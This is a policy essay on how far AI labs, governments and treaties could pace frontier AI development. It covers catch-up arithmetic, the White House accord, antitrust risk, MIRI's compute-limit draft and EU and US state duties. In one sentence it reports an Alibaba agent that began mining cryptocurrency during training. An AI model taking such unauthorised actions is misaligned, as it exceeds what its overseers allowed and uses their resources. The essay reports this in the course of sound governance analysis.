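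*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day. They supported only a direction, because the three steps don't specify a speed.

On November 30, Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent AI models from building their successors with no human involvement. Amodei wants this requirement in a law that also covers risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the overall pace of progress, but still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

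Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and investor pressure, though Amodei said the company might lengthen it. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost absurd. If AI needs six more generations of Claude to escape human control, six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days, a figure that assumes all progress stops during each wait.

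Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Supporters of this view call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". But if Anthropic stopped while OpenAI was equally advanced, OpenAI would reach the next dangerous capability at about the same time as it would have anyway. The case for stopping alone therefore depends mostly on whether the shock would move governments and other labs to act.

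### How soon a follower catches up

Suppose one month of progress is the distance the frontier would move in a month if nobody slowed down. The leaders move at speed u, which is 0.5 if they go at half speed and 0 if they stop. A follower starts g months of progress behind them and moves at speed v. The gap shrinks by v − u each month, so the follower catches up after g/(v − u) months. If v is no greater than u, it never catches up.

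The table uses lags of three and six months, close to the latest measurements for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

| Leaders' speed (u) | Follower's speed (v) | Catch-up time, 3-month lag | Catch-up time, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0 | 0.75 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 12 months | 24 months |
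| 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 or less | Never | Never |

Leaders would probably end the slowdown before the follower caught up. If they slow to half speed while a follower three months behind continues at full speed, the follower catches up in six months. If the leaders insist on keeping a one-month lead, the slowdown lasts only four.

Amodei wants more time before anyone's AI reaches a critical level of capability, so a slowdown is better judged by how long it delays that point than by whether followers catch up. If that level is 12 months beyond today's frontier at the normal pace, leaders working at half speed would take 24 months to reach it. A follower three months behind and working at full speed would get there in 15 months, so the slowdown would add only three months. The delay would be the same if the leaders stopped completely.

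As long as one outsider continues at full speed, the leaders cannot gain more time than that outsider's lag behind them. They cannot gain an extra year if Moonshot stays out and keeps up its normal pace. To gain that year in this example, they would need Moonshot to run at no more than 62.5% of normal speed (15 months of progress in 24 months), and a developer six months behind to run at no more than 75%.

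### What could hold the followers back

A follower that learns from the leaders will slow down when they do. Suppose a share a of its progress comes from its own work and the rest from copying, which can go no faster than the leaders. If the leaders slow to a fraction u of full speed, the follower's speed is a + (1 − a)u, and it closes a gap of g months in g/(a(1 − u)) months. A follower three months behind would catch leaders at half speed in 6 months if all its progress came from its own work, 12 months if half did, and 30 months if a fifth did.

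Nobody has measured how much of any developer's progress comes from copying the leaders. Moonshot's rapid improvement at hacking suggests that it can do a lot without copying. The leaders would also have to keep their unpublished methods secret, since a follower could otherwise use the slowdown to learn them.

A shortage of chips could be a firmer limit. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, and only about a tenth of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in China, where several developers have to share it. The shortage probably matters more as a follower approaches the frontier, because finding out what works, including through failed experiments, takes more compute than repeating what others have done. But the shortage wouldn't restrain Amazon, Meta or xAI, which have American chips and a lot of money.

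Followers could also speed up. If the leaders bought fewer chips during a slowdown, others could buy the chips they left, and some researchers who dislike the slowdown would take their knowledge to a company that hadn't joined. A follower three months behind and moving at 1.2 times the normal speed would catch leaders moving at half speed in a little over four months.

The kind of slowdown matters as much as these limits. Suppose AI doing AI research would soon triple the leading labs' pace, but they held themselves to double, as in the mild version that Ball describes. A follower would then have to more than double today's pace to gain on them. It might manage that, because it would also have AI systems doing research, only a few months behind the leaders' systems. But the leaders would be much harder to catch than they would be in a pause.

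Amodei's waiting period is even milder, because a lab can keep using its older models during the wait. A lab might finish a much stronger model every six months, with each model making its research 20% faster than the last one did. If it waited 90 days before using each new model, it would go without the extra 20% half the time and keep about 92% of its normal speed. A follower three months behind, working at that normal speed, would need three years to catch up. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the lab would keep 75% of its speed, and the follower would need one year. With a 14-day wait, the lab would keep at least 96% of its speed in both cases.

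These figures weaken Anthropic's excuse for choosing 14 days. If Anthropic alone adopted the 90-day wait, a rival six weeks behind would take between 6 and 18 months to catch up. That is a real commercial sacrifice, but Anthropic would have time to see whether others followed and to change its mind if they didn't.

### Who has to be inside

A follower that continues at normal speed will overtake the leaders during a slowdown of T months if it starts less than T(1 − u) months behind. The next table applies this to the developers whose positions are known or roughly known.

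| Slowdown | Lag that allows overtaking | Who would have to join |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop for six weeks | Under 1.5 months | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI as a precaution |
| Half speed for six months | Under 3 months | The same five; Moonshot is on the borderline |
| Half speed for one year | Under 6 months | Also Moonshot and Amazon, and possibly DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba |
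| Half speed for two years | Under 12 months | Probably all of these, and perhaps Mistral |

A slowdown would need Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under any plausible estimates, because their best models are so close that any of them could take the lead within weeks. It is less clear whether Meta and xAI are needed, so leaving either out of even a short slowdown would be risky.

It is much less certain which of the companies further behind must join. Unreleased models could make their true lags longer or shorter than measured. If Moonshot's true lag were six months, it could stay out of a half-speed slowdown for a year before overtaking anyone. A follower could also catch up after one good training run and then fall back.

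Mistral's refusal to slow down therefore matters less than its prominence in the dispute suggests. It is far enough behind that the leaders could go at half speed for a year with little risk of Mistral overtaking them. The risk of Moonshot overtaking them in that time would be greater.

A slowdown can also fail without anyone being overtaken. If customers move to whoever has the newest model, a lab may leave as soon as it starts losing sales. The slowdown is therefore likely to last, at most, until a follower catches up.

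### Could the United States slow down alone?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

Bessent's argument is sound against an open-ended pause. A Chinese developer three months behind would catch up in three months at full speed, or in six at half speed. But by the same arithmetic, the United States could stop for a few weeks, adopt a longer waiting period, or work at a moderately reduced pace for several months without losing its lead. Bessent treats every slowdown as a pause, but most people who signed the July letter did not want a pause.

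Starting in America also has an advantage, because one law could cover every company needed for a short slowdown without relying on any of them to volunteer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Amazon are American companies, and Google DeepMind has an American owner. The US government restrained some of these companies in 2026 without waiting for China. Besides the suspension of Anthropic's strongest models in June, officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). But these orders only limited who could use finished models, and didn't stop either company from training the next ones.

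How long America could sustain a slowdown alone depends on two disputed numbers, the first of which is its lead over China. Independent testers put the best Chinese model about three months behind, while Amodei has spoken of a lead of up to a year. If American labs moved at half speed and Chinese labs at full speed, China would catch up in about 6 months on the testers' estimate and up to 24 months on Amodei's. His higher figure may reflect unreleased models that the testers cannot see, but as the head of a company that wants permission to slow down, he also has a reason to choose a high estimate.

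The second is how fast Chinese developers could go without the American ones ahead of them. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and identifies three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), which would tighten export controls on chips and related technology. If American developers slowed to half speed, a Chinese rival three months behind could catch up in six months at normal speed, or in a year if the controls cut it to 75% of normal speed. Chinese companies would keep the chips they already have, so the effect of the controls would be small at first and grow over time.

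The United States could therefore gain some months of extra safety work by slowing down alone. To get the year or two that Amodei hopes for, it would need either very effective chip controls or China's agreement, and it may be hard to pursue both at once. Amodei wants to try, and the November essay both welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents and calls for maintaining export controls.

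### What six companies signed at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump had invited them after several AI leaders called for a slower pace. The text, archived online by the American Presidency Project, is about a page long and describes itself as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

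It recommends four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
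- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

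The companies do not quite promise to implement even the four layers. They "believe" that each of them "should" do so. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, observes that a government lawyer would strike both words from a real agreement because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a commitment. The word "will" appears only where the companies undertake to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

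Martin's larger objection is that a company will move staff and chips from capability to safety only if that pays at least as well as building a stronger model. Anthropic lost $8 billion from its operations in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it has little room to choose the less profitable option, and the accord does not change that choice. Gan's race model supports the same criticism, because common safety standards without a common limit on speed leave each lab with its reason to hurry.

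Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Amodei credits it with advocating something similar to embedded evaluators, but the resemblance is loose, because a visiting auditor testing a company's controls sees much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. For pacing, "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" is the most accurate summary of the terms, from Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

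Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and every Chinese developer are missing from the accord. If it had limited the speed of development, it could have lasted only for a limited time without Moonshot and Amazon. Instead, signatories audit their own controls. They lose little ground by doing so, which means absent developers gain almost nothing, and the audits make each signatory's models safer no matter who else signs.

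Their absence matters more for the harms the accord tries to prevent. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, but Moonshot has made no comparable commitment to outside audits. Signing would have solved only part of the problem, because the accord asks for monitoring during deployment, and Moonshot can't monitor models whose weights it has published. Meta did sign, but it can't monitor the models it publishes either. Amazon's absence is less worrying because it already has its own safety framework.

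Unlike the other signatories, Nvidia makes its money from chips rather than from leading models. It could have been one of the most useful members of an agreement about speed, because its sales help determine how fast everyone else can develop AI, but the accord contains no commitments for it as a supplier.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Each lab can slow down on its own for any reason, but the law may treat a joint slowdown much like an agreement among carmakers to build fewer cars.

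Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026)). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, when the other three leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They also trace the agreement back to the July letter, whose signatories mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would have been under competition.

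The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow its own work for safety. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They oppose substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani quotes them. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also makes a safety argument, saying that AI could kill everyone if private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

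One day of friendly public statements is weak evidence of an agreement. Nobody named a speed, a date or a way to check compliance, and Google released two stronger models in the following seven weeks. Private talks could be more damaging. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been discussing AI safety with one another before the White House meeting, and the plaintiffs would presumably want to know whether they discussed the pace of development.

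American courts have been unreceptive to public-safety defences of agreements between competitors, which is the kind of defence the companies could offer for a slowdown. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the engineers could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Rivals who set common safety tests have a stronger legal position than rivals who agree to delay their products, and a pacing agreement involves delay almost by definition.

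Amodei anticipated this problem in the September essay, which suggested that the US government should mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them by waiving antitrust restrictions so that they could work together on safety. With a waiver, officials would not have to take part. Martin thinks Trump's signature on a promise of regular meetings could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not act against the labs. Such a signal would protect them less than a waiver, because private customers can bring antitrust cases themselves, as the four subscribers did, and a later administration could take a different view.

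A slowdown alone harms the leading labs' subscribers but helps companies outside the agreement, such as Moonshot, Amazon and Mistral, which get time to catch up and perhaps some impatient customers. They have reason to worry about common standards, however. If the labs that already run expensive tests agree on what counts as a safe model, and customers or governments then insist on those tests, a smaller rival has to meet terms it had no part in writing. Mistral's complaint that the incumbents are consolidating their position fits an agreement on standards far better than a slowdown, and a waiver that covered both would make the complaint much stronger.

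Adding companies to a slowdown makes it last longer but worsens the antitrust problem. A pact between three labs restricts competition less because customers can still switch to Meta or Amazon, but it lasts only until those companies catch up. If they join, customers lose those alternatives, which is what antitrust law exists to prevent. A narrow waiver could limit the damage by allowing companies to discuss a specific measure, such as the length of a waiting period, while forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or release dates.

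A statute would avoid most of this, because companies that obey a limit on the pace of development set by Congress have not made an agreement with each other. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for such a law. The law could cover Meta and Amazon without their consent, but it could not make Moonshot slow down in Beijing.

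## What part would mid-tier developers and their governments play in a treaty?

A treaty could slow Moonshot down in Beijing, which an American law can't do. States, not companies, join treaties, and they then pass laws that bind the companies on their territory. In 1998, for example, the US Congress passed an act requiring American companies to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A mid-tier developer's government would therefore have to regulate the developer, and the developer can influence whether that government joins and what terms it asks for.

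The detailed treaty proposals come from researchers and campaigners, who disagree about which governments would be in charge. For a company like Mistral, that matters almost as much as the limits on training.

### A limit below today's models

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The halt would rely mainly on limits on training compute, measured in operations.

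| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ | Banned |

Several models already exceeded the limit when MIRI proposed it, including DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better training methods and for their uncertainty about what is dangerous.

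A government that joined would have 120 days to find every large cluster of AI chips in the country and move it to a declared site that inspectors could visit. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small firms as well as Mistral.

A developer that wanted to train a model in the monitored range would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Mistral, for example, would need American and Chinese consent to train a medium-sized model in its own French data centre. France would have no such power over American or Chinese developers, because the council that runs the agreement would start with only the United States and China as members, though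 it could add others later.

Staying out would have disadvantages too, because members would cut off the supply of AI chips to countries that refused to join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds sanctions and, if nothing else worked, "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against sites where someone was developing superintelligence.

### Would Mistral's latest training run be legal?

The draft would ban a training run the size of Mistral Large 4's, whose compute we can roughly estimate from the hardware. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the 4,000 or so chips Mistral used for about two months were Nvidia Grace Blackwells. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take around a week to perform 10²² operations. Mistral had 250 times as many chips and ran them for almost nine weeks, so if its chips were only as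 fast as H100s, they would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (250 × 8.7 × 10²²).

Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as H100s, but MIRI's figure assumes chips run at nearly full speed, which they rarely do in training, so the two errors roughly cancel out. That puts Mistral Large 4 at about 20 times the limit, so the run would be illegal even if the estimate were ten times too high.

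To stay within the limit of 10²⁴ operations, Mistral would need a much smaller model or far less data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so training it would reach the limit after about 3.4 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its smaller V3 model on 14.8 trillion.

The rule on existing models would restrict Mistral as well. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company trained Large 4 for three more weeks between the preview and the release of the weights. At the speed assumed above, all 4,000 chips running together would use up the 10²³ allowance in about seven hours, and only 53 of them could run for the full three weeks without exceeding it.

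Mistral could continue much of its business. It could still sell Large 4, and by the same rule of thumb it could train the model on up to 34 billion tokens of a customer's data without asking anyone. None of Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI could build a stronger successor to their current models, but Anthropic and OpenAI would keep selling much stronger models than Mistral's. The treaty would therefore freeze the ranking with Mistral near the bottom. This would make Mistral's complaint that slowing down protects the incumbents much more convincing than it was against the voluntary delays of 2026.

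The draft is also starting to become outdated. It leaves people free to use existing models because its authors thought the models of mid-2025 were safe enough. They warn that once a model is dangerous merely to run, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into company networks, so such controls may already be necessary. But a treaty will largely be unable to control Kimi, whose weights are already public, or any other models Moonshot or Mistral publishes before it takes effect.

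### Proposals that give other countries more say

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes inviting more countries to negotiate. The United States, China and every other country able to make advanced chips would write the agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Organisations with large amounts of AI computing power would report their use of it to their government and the new agency. Taiwan and South Korea would take part from the start because of their chip factories. Having Mistral would not automatically give France a seat, but the rules would bind Mistral if France joined.

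*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* makes a third proposal, an agreement that countries unable to win the AI race could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would increase the penalties in steps, from sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

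The population requirement would be harder for Europe to meet. The EU has about a sixth of the world's GDP but only about a twentieth of its people. Adding India would bring the group past both thresholds, though only just for GDP. Without India or China, the group would need many other populous countries.

This plan would both help and hurt Mistral. The trade rules would keep American and Chinese AI services out of France, leaving Mistral with little competition at home. But the plan is meant to accompany limits on training like MIRI's, and the United States could respond by cutting off Mistral's supply of Nvidia chips. Mistral would have good reason to lobby for the import restrictions and against the training limits. If it succeeded, the plan would protect France's AI industry without improving safety.

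The plan also depends on acting quickly because, by its own account, even total economic isolation may not stop a superpower once it believes superintelligence is close.

### Which governments have leverage?

| Government | Developers | Chips and machines | Market | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All three leading labs (Google DeepMind through its owner), Meta, xAI, Amazon | Nvidia; 72% of AI compute added since 2022 | Largest economy | Security Council veto; seat on MIRI's council |
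| China | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Huawei; about 10% of added compute | Second-largest economy | Security Council veto; seat on MIRI's council |
| France and the EU | Mistral | Data centres, mostly with imported chips | About 450 million people | French Security Council veto; EU trade policy |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's headquarters | Few advanced chip factories | About 70 million people | Security Council veto |
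| Netherlands | No major developer | ASML's chip-making machines | Part of the EU market | Its own export licences |

America's strongest leverage over the followers is its control of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The United States already uses this leverage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China could buy nothing better than the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department also tightened the rules on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. American negotiators could offer to relax these controls in return for limits on training, but relaxing them would help Chinese developers catch up if the deal later collapsed.

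China has developers close to the frontier, and nobody can enforce a global limit without China. Asia Times (2026) reports that it also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South. Those countries could help China shape a treaty open to all governments, even though few of them have a large developer.

The Netherlands may matter more than France, although it has no equivalent of Mistral. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Every large cluster depends on these chips, so a treaty that tracked new chips would need Dutch help. The Dutch government can also refuse an export licence without asking other EU countries, whereas France could not ban imports of American AI by itself, because the EU decides trade policy for all its members.

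Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that such countries could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States, but says the idea is currently far outside mainstream politics. The threat would also be hard to carry out because ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over where they go. ASML has an interest in Mistral's growth too, since it invested €1.3 billion in the company in September 2025.

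European governments could also threaten to build a leading lab together. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) estimates that Europe and its partners could probably pool enough computing power to train frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of them would have to leave jobs in America, so the threat isn't very credible yet.

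Britain can't decide what Google DeepMind releases, but its AI Security Institute has experience testing models from several countries, which a treaty would need. Britain and France could also block UN sanctions against a country that broke the treaty, because each has a veto in the Security Council.

### Does a national champion make a government less willing to sign?

France wants to protect a domestic developer and has repeatedly pushed for softer AI rules. After France failed to block binding EU rules for general-purpose models in 2023, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out longer than Germany and Italy, but it approved the AI Act with the other 26 members in February 2024.

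France took a similar approach to the international AI summits. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm. When France hosted the third summit in February 2025, it called the event the AI Action Summit, and Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. The closing statement contained little about severe risks. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government objected partly because the text didn't deal adequately with national security.

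France therefore tends to sign, but only after weakening the text or changing the subject. It is unclear how much of this is due to Mistral. Germany and Italy both sided with France in 2023, and although Germany had a promising start-up called Aleph Alpha, Italy had no comparable developer. French governments also wanted to avoid depending on American technology long before Mistral existed. That worry is widespread, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that Europe, Japan and others could become permanently dependent on the United States and China. A national champion probably strengthens a government's existing reluctance more than it creates it.

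Nuclear testing is a clearer example of followers rejecting the leaders' terms. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France had tested its first bomb only three years earlier, and China had not yet tested one. Both refused to join a treaty that would have kept them behind. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980.

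MIRI's compute limit would put France in a similar position. France would be more likely to accept a treaty that slowed the leading labs first and let Mistral catch up to a common level. It might also accept MIRI's stricter limit in return for a seat on the council and guaranteed access to the best existing models. Such a deal would fit the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which would let powerful states join the council and offer members access to AI infrastructure.

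The French government also has interests that Mistral doesn't share. A treaty that kept dangerous models away from criminals would protect French hospitals and banks even if it blocked Mistral's next model. Mistral may be influential in Paris, but if a serious cyberattack hit France, the government might well decide it had more to gain from signing.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are still far from agreeing to limit anyone's training runs. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls them the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation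 On AI* (2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (November 17, 2026) found that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would be most useful for incidents that a developer notices itself, such as the Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training. It would work less well for open models, because if criminals in a third country used Kimi to attack an American company, Moonshot and the Chinese government might not know. The channel also links only the American and Chinese governments, so it would not cover an accident at Mistral.

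The talks may be more useful than the hotline. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries plan to share methods for testing models. Before the September summit, the analyst Paul Triolo expected them to try to agree on basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. That definition could decide which mid-tier developers a later agreement covers. Mistral Large 4, for example, would probably be covered if the definition used a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, like the EU's, but not if it was based on capability.

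President Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither leader has shown much interest in a shared limit on the pace of AI development. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

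Even so, China may be more open to limits than American politicians assume. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead. A lead gives American negotiators something to trade, but if they never offer to trade it, China has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind.

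Most other governments have only looser forums. The AI summits that began at Bletchley continued in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027. The UN has set up a dialogue on AI governance open to all its members. These meetings give France and its neighbours a voice, but none has produced a binding limit on development.

### Are two governments enough?

Anthropic says China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented labs pursuing frontier AI. The two countries also have most of the AI computing power added in recent years. Together they could therefore slow frontier development until another country caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, they expect the next country to take a couple of years.

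Far more countries could break a permanent limit, and the stricter it is, the more governments have to enforce it. About 80 H100s running for a year at 40% of full speed would perform 10²⁴ operations. At MIRI's prices they would cost $2.5 million, which almost any government and thousands of companies could afford. A training run like Mistral Large 4's takes a much larger cluster, but many countries could still acquire one.

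Better training methods would add to the number. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match Mistral Large 4 in less than three years without exceeding the 10²⁴ limit. Their draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Such research is harder to inspect than a data centre, and restricting it would probably meet more resistance from countries with their own developers.

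So the United States and China could start alone, but they would soon need the suppliers of chips and machines, and eventually France and every other country with a sizeable data centre. They would have to begin those talks well before the first two years were over. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent negotiation to agree on START, their 1991 nuclear weapons treaty, even though only two governments had to be satisfied.

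## Does a developer that is not leading owe less?

No treaty limits AI development yet, so developers' legal duties come mostly from the EU and a few American states. Those duties depend on a developer's training compute and revenue, not on how far it trails the leaders. Mistral therefore owes about as much as Anthropic under European law and probably nothing under California's. Morally, a developer behind the frontier has less of a duty to search for new dangers or to slow down, but it has the same duty as anyone else to test its models before release, be honest about their risks and take care with releases it can't undo.

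### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act puts basic duties on every company, including foreign ones, that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. They must document the model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A company that publishes its model under a free and open licence does not have to provide the documentation.

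The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers of these models lose the open-licence exemption. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must also reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company above it can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

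The Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, report on each model, use outside evaluators in most cases and report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Mistral and some smaller companies had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories.

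Signatories must show their safety framework to the EU's AI Office, but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps manage the risk. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public can't see. An unpublished framework would help Mistral meet its European duties, but it wouldn't fulfil the promise Mistral made in Seoul to publish one.

One clause in the Code does depend on competitive position. A developer doesn't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting models from theft if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Mistral Large 4 scores well below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it would probably be exempt. The exemption is sensible, because nobody gains much by stealing a model weaker than a free one.

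### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Under the statute's text, published by Counsel Stack, computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold along with the original training run. All developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

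New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and its main duties now apply to developers above the same two thresholds. They will have 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, notes that legislators in both states considered mandatory outside evaluations but dropped them. Illinois kept them in SB 315, which its legislature approved in 2026.

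Anthropic is above all these thresholds. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, says leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion.

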